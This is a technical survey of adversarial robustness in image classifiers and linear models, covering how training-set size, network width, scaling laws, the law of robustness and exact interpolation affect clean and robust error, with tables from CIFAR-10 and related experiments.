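With the correct solution, the medium regime disappears. For any ε below the signal, more data makes $u > \varepsilon$ more likely and $u < -\varepsilon$ less likely, so the clean loss can only fall. The strong regime remains when ε is above the signal, but the model ends up ignoring the input instead of reversing its predictions. At $\varepsilon = 1.5$, the weight is nonzero only when the signal appears larger than it is by chance. This happens less often with more data, so the weight tends to zero.

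The main theorem of Chen and colleagues, which concerns the gap in clean loss between the adversarially trained model and an ordinary one, holds up better. The two models' weights differ only when $|u|$ is below ε, and the correction reduces that difference from 2 to 1, so every gap is exactly half the published size and rises and falls at the same sample sizes. At $\varepsilon = 0.9$, the corrected gaps for the four sample sizes in the table are 0.03, 0.17, 0.38 and 0.34. Both models improve with every example, but the ordinary one improves faster at first, so the gap can widen while the adversarially trained model is getting better.

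### More data hurting in other simple models

Some evidence that more data can hurt doesn't depend on the faulty formula. Min and colleagues simulated a one-dimensional classifier whose loss counts errors directly, with signal and noise both equal to 1. More data lowered clean error at budgets up to about 0.5 and raised it at budgets above the signal. Between 0.7 and 1.0, clean error rose and then fell, so a medium regime can still occur with a different loss. For a two-dimensional support vector machine with a mean of 1 in each dimension, more data already hurt at a budget of 0.7. In one-dimensional linear regression with Gaussian inputs, more data went from helping to hurting at a budget between 0.6 and 0.8.

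They also proved a result for a deliberately artificial problem. Points from the two classes lie on two parallel rows, at heights μ and −μ, and the classifier is a boundary made of horizontal pieces. Where no training point constrains it, the boundary stays at height zero, which separates the rows perfectly. When ε exceeds 2μ, protecting one training point pushes the nearby boundary past the opposite row, so the point facing it is misclassified. Each newly sampled position adds such an error, so more data always hurts. The result depends heavily on the classifier being perfect before training.

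The high-dimensional regression model of Javanmard and colleagues gives a less contrived case. With unit signal and noise, half as many examples as parameters and a budget of about 1.4, clean error is 1.79. With unlimited data, it rises to 2 because the same budget sets all the weights to zero. At a budget of 0.5, however, clean error falls from 2.40 to 1.23 with the same increase in data. The explanation is similar to the one for the single weight. In a small training set, chance correlations between inputs and labels add to the real ones, so a budget that would eliminate all the weights with unlimited data leaves some nonzero. These weights are noisy but still carry some signal.

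More data hurts in these examples because the training budget stays fixed. In their classification model, Vilucchio and colleagues retune both the training budget and the regularization for each sample size, and more data lowers every error.

### Networks with more images

The experiments by Min and colleagues cover Gaussian mixtures, support vector machines and linear regression, so the evidence on deep networks comes from work with other aims. Raghunathan and colleagues came close to a direct test on CIFAR-10, because they kept the budgets fixed while the training set grew. The extra clean error from adversarial training shrank with more images. Clean error also falls with more images under ordinary training, so the total clean error of the adversarially trained networks must have fallen too, which matches the weak regime.

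*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by Carmon and colleagues, added 500,000 images to the CIFAR-10 training set from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. An ordinary classifier chose the 50,000 images that best fitted each class and labeled them, and robust training then used all 550,000 images. When training used random noise instead of an attack, the extra images raised certified accuracy, the share of test images with guaranteed robustness, by 3–5 percentage points. In ordinary training, the same images raised clean accuracy by only 0.4 points. The extra data therefore improved robustness more than ordinary accuracy, as the Gaussian theorem would suggest.

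*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that increasing the number of extra images from 200,000 to 500,000 raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.83 points. A newly selected set of 500,000 images added another 0.71 points over the set from Carmon and colleagues. The paper concludes that more images help as long as they resemble CIFAR-10, but that the more images are extracted, the less likely each is to belong to one of the ten classes. In the linear models, by contrast, every new example comes from the same distribution as the test data.

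Image generators reduce this problem because they can produce new images in the style of CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% robust accuracy under AutoAttack in 2023 with images from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into images step by step. Bartoldson and colleagues then trained networks of eight sizes on 5 million to 100 million generated images, almost always using each image only once. For perfect synthetic data, their fitted law for the test loss is

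$$L = \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of network parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other symbols are fitted constants. Because $D$ appears only in the second term, more images can't reduce the loss due to limited network size or the floor $E$. The two exponents are nearly equal, with α about 8% larger than β, so increasing the data by some factor shrinks its term almost as much, proportionally, as the same increase in network size shrinks the other.

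The floor depends on image quality, measured by how closely the statistics of generated images match those of real ones. The floor was about 0.56 with one of the best generators, compared with 0.48 for hypothetical perfect images. A very poor generator made extra images much less useful. The loss in this law combines clean and robust performance, so it doesn't describe either one separately.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* measures learning curves for networks with guaranteed robustness instead of adversarially trained ones. The networks are 1-Lipschitz, so their outputs can't change by more than their inputs do. With total training compute held constant, each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about five percentage points of certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, so accuracy grew roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of images rather than as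 a power law. Across datasets, the curves were S-shaped. They started almost flat on CIFAR-100, where small subsets gave close to chance accuracy, and leveled off on MNIST as accuracy approached 100%.

The paper suggests that this growth is slow because images fill the space around a test image slowly. The distance to the nearest training image should shrink like $n^{-1/d^\star}$, where $d^\star$ is an effective dimension that the paper estimates at about 28 for CIFAR-10. Doubling the training set then shortens the distance by only 2.4%, and halving the distance takes about 270 million times as many images. With up to a million generated images, 1-Lipschitz networks of fixed size kept improving, but the gains eventually diminished. The gains held up better for randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and combines the results.

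The benefit of data looks smaller for models trained mostly without attacks. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times as much training data was associated with a 3.2-point lower success rate for attacks such as geometric masks and image corruptions. These attacks have no norm budget, and models with more data also tended to be larger, so the result doesn't test any of the three regimes.

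### Clean and robust accuracy together

On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, networks trained with more data have had both higher clean accuracy and higher robust accuracy.

| Network | Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and colleagues | 50,000 labelled | 87% | 47% |
| *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* | 500,000 more, unlabelled | 90.7% | 59.1% |
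| Bartoldson and colleagues, generated images only | Generated | 93.3% | 71.7% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, best network | 500 million, mostly generated | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The networks also differ in architecture, training loss and the attack used for testing, so data alone can't account for all of the improvement. The robust accuracy in the first row was measured with PGD, which is usually a weaker attack than the AutoAttack used in the last two rows. But if more data raised clean error at this budget, the other improvements would have had to more than offset that increase every time. The controlled comparisons, which vary only the number of images, also show improvement, though those with added images have fuller results for robust accuracy than for clean accuracy.

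A budget of 8/255 also seems too small to put CIFAR-10 as a whole in the strong regime. In the corrected linear model, that regime ends with a classifier that ignores its input. But the best network in the table still classifies nearly three quarters of attacked images correctly, and participants in the human study could still recognize most of the rest, so most images still contain information about their label after the attack.

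The same budget can still be strong for individual features. If the coordinates of the linear model have different means, those with means above ε improve with more data, while the weights on those with means below ε tend to zero. Clean loss can then rise or fall. CIFAR-10 seems to contain useful features that are weak in this sense. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, leaving only about 2% of the variance. An ordinary network still reached 85% test accuracy on what remained, but a 1-Lipschitz network had only 9% certified accuracy at the small budget of 36/255. Robust training has to give up most of the useful information in the remaining directions, however many images it has. The rising clean accuracy in the table suggests that larger datasets let networks learn enough from the stronger features to outweigh any further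 loss from the weaker ones.

The very large perturbation budgets that Shaeiri and colleagues used are more likely to produce a strong regime, but their experiments varied the budget, not the number of images. Testing the prediction would require fixing such a budget, training on increasingly large subsets of the images, and checking whether clean accuracy eventually falls.

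## Whether larger networks are less robust

If only the number of parameters per training image mattered, widening a network would have the same effect as training it on less data. The random features model roughly predicts this. In that model, adversarial training gives a higher robust error when there are many features per training example. This is the last of the six predictions, and most experiments on deep networks have found the opposite. However, the theoretical curves describe a model without a tuned penalty, and regularization changes the effect of size in both the theory and the experiments.

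### Robust error in the random features model

In the model of Hassani and Javanmard, the true weight vector has length 1 and the label noise has variance $\tau^2$. Training and testing use the same budget ε. The formula for robust error depends on $N/d$ and $n/d$ separately. The simulations that confirmed it used $d = 100$, $n = 300$ and $\tau^2 = 0.5$.

When the attack budget is almost zero, robust error equals clean error and shows double descent. It rises to a peak at $N/n = 1$, where the network has just enough weights to fit every training label, and then falls, but a larger budget changes this curve.

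| Budget ε | Other settings | Robust error as $N/n$ grows |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | $n/d = 3$, $\tau^2 = 0.5$ | Peaks at $N/n = 1$, then falls to its lowest value at infinite width |
| Up to 0.5 | $n/d = 3$, no noise | Reaches its lowest value at a finite $N/n$ above 1, then rises |
| Up to 0.05 | $n/d = 3$, $\tau^2 = 0.5$ | Behaves much the same as in the row above |
| 0.1 | $n/d$ = 100 or 1,000, one noise level | Rises over the whole range |
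| 1 or more | $n/d = 3$, three noise levels | Rises to a peak, then falls, but never below the error of predicting zero |

With an attack, the peak lies above $N/n = 1$ and moves to larger $N/n$ as ε grows. This is probably because adversarial training penalizes large weights, so a network with $N = n$ no longer fits the label noise exactly and needs more features to fit it that closely.

The attack in the last row is very strong because at $\varepsilon = 1$ it can shift the true rule's prediction by 1, which is that prediction's standard deviation. A network that predicts zero for every input has an error of $1 + \tau^2$ under any attack, or 1.5 in the simulations. The trained networks did worse than this at every width. Zero weights were possible in training, so a trained network's robust error on its training set can't exceed about 1.5, and its higher test error must come from overfitting.

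Fitting the data also helps little at this budget. The linear regression formula gives zero weights as the best linear model at this noise level for any ε above about 1.02, even with unlimited data.

The simplicity of the task also favours small networks. When $n/d = 100$, a network with one feature for every two training examples has 50 features per input coordinate, which is plenty for a linear rule. Classifying photographs requires a more complicated function, so an image classifier may keep improving at widths well beyond the point where this model stops.

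### How extra features can hurt

More features can't make the best available network worse, because the network can give the new ones zero weight. They can even make it less sensitive to attack. Let $W$ be the matrix whose rows are the random vectors $w_j$. In high dimensions, the worst perturbation changes the output by about ε times the length $s$ of the input gradient, and for this network

$$s^2 \approx \tfrac14\|W^\top\theta\|_2^2 + \tfrac14\|\theta\|_2^2.$$

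The first term is the squared slope of the network's linear part. The second term, which a linear model lacks, arises because only about half of the ReLU units are active at any given input. Suppose the network has to reproduce a linear function with weight vector $b$. With more features it can spread the work more thinly, which makes $\|\theta\|_2$ smaller, and the shortest gradient it can achieve has length

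$$s = \|b\|_2\sqrt{\frac{N}{N-d}}.$$

With $d = 100$, a network of 300 features is at least 22% more sensitive than the linear function it imitates, and a network of 3,000 features is at least 2% more sensitive.

With unlimited data, extra features could therefore only help, but with 300 noisy examples they also give the network more ways to fit the noise, which lowers the training loss just as fitting signal does. The net effect of width depends on how strongly other factors limit the fit.

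### What tuning changes

A strong enough ridge penalty drives all the weights to zero, so a random features model with the best penalty can't do worse than predicting zero. The curves for $\varepsilon \ge 1$ therefore can't come from a model with a tuned penalty. They show the effect of adversarial training when almost nothing else restrains the weights.

Vilucchio and colleagues tuned the ridge penalty and the training budget in their classification model. The label depends on $d$ hidden variables through a linear rule, and the learner sees $p$ noisy features. When $p$ exceeds $d$, the first $d$ features are copies of the hidden variables with noise added, and the rest are pure noise. Each hidden variable has variance $1/d$ and the noise in each feature has variance $1/p$, so at $p = 4d$ the noise in an informative feature has a quarter of the signal's variance. Adding features makes the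 informative ones less noisy but also adds irrelevant ones. The attacker perturbs the hidden variables, much as an attack on an image changes a network's features by changing the pixels.

With optimal tuning, robust error stayed flat or rose slightly as $p/n$ grew. This suggests that much of the harm in the earlier curves comes from poor regularization. The comparison isn't controlled, though, because the loss, the data and the point of attack also differ from those of Hassani and Javanmard.

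The paper also asks what happens when the attacker may not change the correct answer. In this model, such a label-preserving perturbation must be at right angles to the true weight vector. The paper defines two errors under these attacks. The consistent robust error counts every input that the classifier gets wrong under attack, including those it already got wrong. The consistent boundary error counts only the inputs that the attack turns from right to wrong. It follows that

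$$\text{consistent robust error} = \text{clean error} + \text{consistent boundary error}.$$

As the number of features grew, boundary error rose slightly but consistent robust error fell, so clean error must have fallen by more than boundary error rose.

These trends eventually reverse. For logistic loss and ℓ2 budgets, Vilucchio and colleagues proved that as $p/n$ goes to infinity with $n/d$ fixed, the classifier's correlation with the true weights tends to zero. Its clean error then approaches 50%, which raises the consistent robust error. The boundary error falls only because the classifier gets fewer clean inputs right.

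Their test with a ReLU network varied the number of input features from 1,000 to 16,000 and kept the width fixed at 256 hidden units. They describe training the network with ordinary cross-entropy loss, weight decay and early stopping, and mention attacks only at test time. As $p/n$ grew, standard robust error and boundary error rose, while consistent robust error fell because clean error improved. The pattern therefore isn't limited to linear classifiers, but the experiment doesn't show what happens when an adversarially trained network gets wider.

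Another of their experiments did use adversarial training, on pairs of classes from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Boundary error again rose with the number of features, while consistent robust error rose or fell depending on the amount of data. But the classifier was linear in random features of the images, and the labels came from another linear classifier. The experiment tests whether the Gaussian theory holds for real images, but it doesn't involve training hidden layers.

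### Deep networks of different widths

Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017 that larger networks resisted attacks better on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their smallest MNIST networks couldn't learn a useful classifier when trained against PGD. A very small network may lack the capacity to represent any robust classifier. This problem hardly arises in the random features model because the true rule there is linear.

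Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, measured the effect of width more systematically. They trained wide residual networks of depth 28 on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and varied the width factor, which multiplies the number of channels in each layer. Among networks trained to the end, robust error showed double descent, with the second fall starting at a width factor of about 5. Robust error was 51.4% at a width factor of 10 and 48.8% at 20, the largest width tested.

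Robust error often gets worse late in training, so the comparison also includes the lowest robust error that each network reached at any checkpoint. This best-checkpoint error kept falling as the networks became wider, and was 43.2% for a width factor of 10 and 41.8% for a width factor of 20.

The sweep therefore has a peak, as the solvable models predict, but not where they predict it. A network with a width factor of 10 has about 36 million parameters, so one with a width factor of 5 has about a quarter as many, or 180 per training image. In the random features model without an attack, the peak is at one parameter per example. This parameter count is a crude measure, since a convolutional network uses each weight at many positions in the image and has ten outputs. Rice and colleagues also note that the peak came well before the networks could fit every attacked training image.

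*Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Singla, Singla and colleagues, 2021) repeated the sweep with the usual ReLU activation, which has a sharp corner at zero, and with SiLU, which multiplies its input by a sigmoid and has a similar shape but bends gradually. The peak appeared again with ReLU, but with SiLU robust error fell steadily as the networks widened. A SiLU network with a width factor of 4 did about as well as a ReLU network with a width factor of 15. At large widths, both kinds reached about the same error.

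The activation matters because it affects how sharply the whole network can bend. For a two-layer network $f(x) = w_2^\top\sigma(W_1x)$, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input is

$$W_1^\top\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\sigma''(W_1x)\odot w_2\big)\,W_1,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If $\sigma''$ is small everywhere, the network needs larger weights to produce the same curvature, and weight decay discourages those.

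In a smaller network, a ResNet-18, replacing ReLU with SiLU had a strong regularizing effect but did not raise final test robustness. At the end of training, the ReLU version correctly classified 82.5% of attacked training images and 49.3% of attacked test images, compared with 56.2% and 48.9% for the SiLU version.

Early stopping limits how closely a network fits its training set, much as a tuned ridge penalty does in the solvable model. With early stopping, the wider networks of Rice and colleagues had lower robust error throughout the sweep. These results favour the tuned theory over the untuned one in one respect, since regularization largely removes the harm from extra size. But the tuned theory predicts that robust error stays almost flat as size increases, whereas the networks' robust error kept falling.

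These sweeps don't show whether the peak moves to larger widths as the budget ε grows, because each used only one budget. One could test this by repeating the ReLU sweep at several values of ε, without early stopping, and recording the width at which robust error peaks.

### Clean accuracy and stability

A wider network can have lower robust error without resisting attacks any better if it classifies more clean images correctly. Hassani and Javanmard cite a 2021 study by Wu and colleagues that separated these effects by measuring perturbation stability, the extent to which a network's predictions stay the same under attack. Wider networks had better clean accuracy but often worse stability, which could reduce their overall robustness.

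The results of Rice and colleagues allow a rough version of this comparison. Robust error minus clean error gives the share of test images that the network classifies correctly without an attack but incorrectly under one.

| Network | Clean error | Robust error | Right to wrong under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 18.2% | 46.9% | 28.7% |
| Wide residual network, width factor 10 | 13.9% | 43.2% | 29.3% |

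The larger network's robust error was 3.7 points lower, mostly because its clean error was lower. The attack succeeded on 35% of the images that the smaller network had classified correctly, and on 34% for the larger network. The networks differ in depth as well as width, and their checkpoints were selected differently, so small differences in the last column mean little.

This split resembles the label-preserving errors in the model of Vilucchio and colleagues, where extra features mainly improve clean accuracy and do little for stability. More data may change the balance. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters that had 6.9% clean error and 28.4% robust error under AutoAttack. Their best network, which was larger and trained on more images, had 6.3% clean error and 26.3% robust error. Most of the drop in robust error came from fewer successful attacks, and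 the rest from better clean accuracy. Because network size and the number of images both changed, the comparison can't separate their effects.

### Model size, data and compute

Two groups have fitted scaling laws, which are simple formulas for performance as a function of the resources used in training. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the architecture, the loss, the activation, the number of attack steps and the length of training. Some runs added a million generated images. For the best network at each level of compute, they fitted

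$$\text{robust accuracy} = C\times(\text{compute})^{0.01}.$$

By this formula, ten times as much compute multiplies robust accuracy by only 1.023, which would raise 60% to about 61.4%. Doubling robust accuracy would take about $10^{30}$ times as much compute. Extrapolating that far is unrealistic because the runs covered only a hundredfold range of compute, but the gains within that range were clearly small.

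Comparing networks by training compute doesn't isolate the effect of size, because compute also goes to more attack steps and longer training. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the effect of size depended on the data. Without generated images, the choice of loss and the use of weight averaging explained much of the variation in robustness. Those choices mattered less, and network size mattered more, when generated images were added.

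The scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues gives a simple explanation. It has one term for network size, $A/N^\alpha$, and another for the number of images, $B/D^\beta$. On a small dataset, the image term is large and a bigger network can't reduce it. With enough images, the size term accounts for more of the remaining loss.

That formula cannot represent harm from extra parameters, because $A/N^\alpha$ always falls as $N$ rises. The runs it was fitted to still provide some evidence against a peak. The networks had between 6 and 316 million parameters, and the ratio of parameters to images ran from about 0.06 to 63. The formula fit these runs accurately, and it would have fit poorly if there had been a large peak near one parameter per image. But these networks used SiLU and rarely saw an image twice, so they had little opportunity for the kind of overfitting that produces a peak.

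Larger networks can still be less robust when training compute is fixed, because each image takes more compute and the network trains on fewer images. In 2023, Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% robust accuracy with a 267-million-parameter network. With the same training compute, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.59% by training a 79-million-parameter network on more images. They also estimated that a network half the most efficient size needs only about 10% more compute to reach the same loss.

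The most efficient way to split compute between network size and dataset size depends on the quality of the generated images. With good images, ten times as much compute should go into a network about 3.6 times as large and a dataset about 2.7 times as large, according to one fit. With the poorest images, the factors were about 5.4 and 1.9. Poor images add less, so more of the compute should go into network size.

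Neither group found that size alone comes close to solving the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human performance on attacked CIFAR-10 images would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations even with unlimited data. That many operations would take 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024 about 3,000 years.

### The law of robustness

A 2021 theorem by Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke seems to contradict the random features result. Their law of robustness concerns the Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which a function's output can change as its input moves. As Hassani and Javanmard state the law, a function with $N$ parameters that fits $n$ noisy training labels smoothly in $d$ dimensions must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about

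$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{N}}.$$

With $N = n$, the constant is at least about $\sqrt d$. To keep it from growing with the dimension, the function needs about $nd$ parameters, $d$ times as many as it needs to fit the labels. For CIFAR-10, $nd$ is about 154 million. This is only a rough guide, because the law leaves out constant factors and assumes inputs that, unlike photographs, spread out in all directions, such as random points on a sphere.

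The proof works by counting. In high dimensions, a smooth function is nearly constant over most random inputs, so any one smooth function is extremely unlikely to match $n$ noisy labels. A function with Lipschitz constant $L$ matches them with probability roughly $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $N$ parameters can represent roughly $e^N$ distinguishable functions. For one of them to fit the labels, $N$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the law.

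The law and the random features curves are compatible because the law applies only to models that fit noisy labels more closely than the true rule does. A small network that doesn't fit the labels can be perfectly smooth, as in the extreme case of one that predicts zero everywhere. Hassani and Javanmard note that it's unclear why fitting the training data exactly should help robustness, and that a network with few parameters may do better with some training error.

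The law also gives only a lower bound on the number of parameters a smooth fit requires, so it does not guarantee that training a large network will find such a fit. In the random features model, a wider network can represent the true rule with less sensitivity to attack, but training on limited data may select weights that fit the noise.

Even a smooth fit to noisy labels doesn't guarantee a low robust test error. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, proved this for squared loss with labels between −1 and 1. Let $\sigma^2$ be the label noise, $\hat R_0$ the clean training error, $L$ the Lipschitz constant and ρ the ℓ2 perturbation budget. Then

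$$\text{robust test error} - \text{robust training error} \;\ge\; \sigma^2 - \Big(\sqrt{\hat R_0} + L\rho\Big)^2.$$

An attack can move the output by at most $L\rho$, so a network that fits the training labels exactly has a robust training error of at most $(L\rho)^2$. On new data, no predictor can have an average squared error below $\sigma^2$. If $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ and $L\rho = 0.1$, the network's robust training error is at most 0.01, but its robust test error is at least 0.25. Making the network smoother lowers the first bound but not the second.

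More and colleagues also studied the law for inputs from any bounded distribution. An earlier extension had shown that the Lipschitz constant must then be at least of order $n^{1/d}$. More and colleagues obtained the same order by analysing all functions with a given Lipschitz constant together. When they considered only functions with small robust loss, the bound also depended on the perturbation budget and on how small that loss was. These general bounds are very weak for images, since $n^{1/d}$ is about 1.004 with 50,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions.

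More and colleagues also cite an extension of the law from squared loss to a broad family that includes common classification losses, so the choice of loss is no longer a reason to doubt that the law applies to image classifiers. Its assumption that a good network fits its training data very closely is harder to apply to them. At every width Rice and colleagues tried, the checkpoint with the lowest robust test error had a higher robust training error than the final network.

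## Fitting the training data exactly and training for longer

A large network trained for long enough can usually fit its training set exactly, and in ordinary training this does little harm to its test performance. In adversarial training, robust test error often starts to rise partway through, while robust training error keeps falling. Linear models partly explain this difference, because in them an exact fit raises test error more under attack than on clean inputs.

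### Why an exact fit costs more under attack

Suppose a linear model predicts well, but its training labels contain errors of typical size 1. The model can fit these errors by putting weight on input coordinates that carry no signal. Suppose there are 100 training examples and 10,000 such coordinates, each with standard deviation 0.1. The smallest weight vector that fits every label error has an ℓ2 norm of about 1. On a new input, these extra weights change the prediction by about 0.1, which adds only 0.01 to the clean squared error. But an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε = 0.5 can push the input along the extra weights and shift the prediction by ε times their norm, or about 0.5.

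*On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) cites a 2024 proof by Hao and Zhang that, in some linear models, the clean error of the exact fit approaches its ideal value while its robust error grows without limit.

An exact fit can do harm even without label noise. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, solved ridge regression in the proportional limit. They trained without attacks and tested with label-preserving attacks, which move inputs only at right angles to the true weights $\theta_0$ (here of length 1). Let $a$ be the length of the part of $\theta_0$ that the model fails to recover, and $o$ the length of the fitted weights at right angles to $\theta_0$. Clean error is $R = a^2 + o^2$, and

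$$\text{robust error} = a^2 + (1+\varepsilon^2)\,o^2 + 2\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\varepsilon\,o\,\sqrt{R}.$$

Clean error weights the two parts equally, but an attack increases the error caused by the stray weights $o$. The values below follow from the formulas for $n/p = 1/4$ and $\varepsilon = 0.4$. Both errors measure distance from the true output, so a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1 on each.

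| Label noise $\sigma^2$ | Fit | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exact, smallest norm | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| 0 | Ridge, best for robust error | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | Exact, smallest norm | 0.82 | 1.15 |
| 0.2 | Ridge, best for clean error | 0.80 | 1.05 |
| 0.2 | Ridge, best for robust error | 0.88 | 0.98 |

Without noise, no ridge penalty gives a lower clean error than the exact fit. That fit recovers a quarter of $\theta_0$ and has stray weights with $o^2 = 0.19$. The penalty that minimizes robust error halves the recovered share but cuts $o^2$ to 0.05. With noise, the exact fit's clean error is only 2% above the best ridge value, but its robust error is 17% above the best ridge value and higher than the robust error of always predicting zero.

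### Spikes at the training points

Peng and Yang's own result concerns nonlinear regression with a smooth true function, noisy labels and inputs spread over a $d$-dimensional unit cube. Earlier work showed that a method can fit every label exactly and still reduce clean error at the best possible rate as data accumulate. The fitted function stays close to a good smooth estimate almost everywhere, with a narrow spike at each training point to match its noisy label. A random test input almost never lands on a spike, but an attacker can move it onto one.

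The harm from an exact fit depends on how many training points lie within the attacker's reach. If the attacker can change each coordinate by $r$, a typical input has about $n(2r)^d$ training points in range. With $r = 0.01$ in two dimensions, that is 0.04 points when $n = 100$ and 4 when $n = 10{,}000$. Peng and Yang proved that when this number is small, an exact fit adds an error proportional to it. When the number stays above a constant, robust error no longer tends to zero. If it grows faster than $\log n$, robust error grows without limit, because the attacker can pick the largest label error among more and more points. The bound covers every method that fits the data this closely, so no choice of architecture avoids the problem. Leaving residuals of order $\sqrt{\log n}$ removes the harm.

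More data can therefore make an exact fit less robust at a fixed attack size. In one simulation with a single input variable, the robust error of an estimator that fits every label rose from 1.23 to 2.25 when the sample size increased from 80 to 300. With the same increase, the robust error of a smooth estimator fell from 0.19 to 0.12.

They also trained a network with three hidden layers to predict the fuel consumption of cars from weight and horsepower, using 300 training examples and no adversarial training. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, its clean error rose by 14%, from 0.60 to 0.68, while robust error more than doubled, from 1.31 to 3.04. With seven input variables, robust error rose less relative to clean error. This fits the theory, because training points are further apart in higher dimensions.

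The same property limits what the theorem explains about images. Photographs of different classes are much further apart than the usual perturbation budgets, so an attacker can't turn a test photograph into a training photograph of another class. Adversarial training also fits a whole region around each training image, which rules out a spike at a single point.

### Adversarially trained classifiers without label noise

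In linear regression, adversarial training can't fit every perturbed training point exactly unless all the weights are zero, because even with zero residuals on the unperturbed points, the worst-case loss on each example is $\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_*^2$. A linear classifier only has to put each perturbed point on the correct side of its boundary, which is often possible when there are more dimensions than examples.

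Donhauser and colleagues studied this case with logistic regression, an ℓ∞ attack and labels that depend on a single input coordinate. With eight dimensions per training example and a perturbation budget of 0.1, they kept reducing the ridge penalty after the classifier had already fitted every perturbed training point. Both clean and robust test error rose substantially. Running gradient descent for longer without a penalty had a similar effect.

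They attribute the harm to a change in which margin training maximizes. A strong penalty leads training to maximize the average margin over the training examples, which favours putting most of the weight on the coordinate that determines the label. With almost no penalty, training maximizes the smallest margin instead. High-dimensional training inputs are nearly at right angles to one another, so increasing the margin on the hardest example means spreading weight over many irrelevant coordinates. For a fixed Euclidean length, weights spread this way have a larger ℓ1 norm, so an ℓ∞ attack does more damage.

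An ordinary attack at this budget pushes about 8% of the training points across the true boundary, which makes their labels wrong. To rule this out as the cause, Donhauser and colleagues also trained against attacks that never cross the boundary. Robust error was about the same, and a ridge penalty still reduced it.

### Robust overfitting in deep networks

Rice and colleagues observed this late rise in robust test error in deep networks and called it robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a wide residual network reached its lowest robust error, 43.2%, shortly after the learning rate first dropped at epoch 100 of 200. By the end of training, the error had risen to 51.4%. Robust error also rose late in training on every other dataset they tried, including CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs.

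| Dataset and norm | Lowest robust error | Final robust error | Clean error at lowest robust error | Final clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| SVHN, ℓ2 | 25.2% | 26.4% | 7.2% | 7.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 11.3% | 11.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 56.8% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 39.9% |
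| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 63.0% | 94.8% | 40.1% | 63.2% |

The perturbation budgets on the three smaller datasets were 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 128/255 for ℓ2. The ImageNet results come from continuing to train MadryLab's released networks, and the final errors fluctuated a great deal.

In five of the eight rows, clean error fell slightly while robust error rose. The same happens in noiseless ridge regression, where clean error falls from 0.82 to 0.75 and robust error rises from 0.96 to 1.02 as the penalty decreases to zero from the value that minimizes robust error. The logistic regression experiments match these rows less well, because clean error also rose in those experiments.

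The late rise in robust error isn't specific to one training procedure. Smoother learning-rate schedules also led to robust overfitting, and their best checkpoints were worse. Robust error rose from 53.7% to 59.8% in one-step FGSM training, without catastrophic collapse, and from 45.0% to 50.6% in TRADES, a method that explicitly balances clean and robust error. The published TRADES result of 43.4% came from an early checkpoint. With the same attack and architecture, ordinary adversarial training stopped at its best checkpoint had 42.3% robust error. Much of the apparent progress since the original PGD method therefore came from early stopping.

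### Early stopping against norm penalties

If deep networks behave like the linear models, a well-chosen penalty should be able to replace early stopping. In least squares, gradient descent fits the strongest patterns in the inputs first, so stopping it early acts much like a ridge penalty. Rice and colleagues compared the two approaches for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They chose the stopping point using 1,000 held-out training images rather than the test set. They also tried cutout, which masks a patch of each image, and mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels.

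| Method | Lowest robust error | Final robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| ℓ1 penalty | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| ℓ2 penalty | 46.4% | 51.4% or 55.2% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| 500,000 extra unlabelled images | 40.2% | 47.1% |

The paper gives two values for the final error with the ℓ2 penalty, and the error with early stopping is at least 4.5 points lower than either. Weak penalties did not prevent overfitting. Strong ones closed the gap between training and test error by making the network perform badly on both sets. Adding the ℓ2 penalty to early stopping lowered the error by only another 0.3 points.

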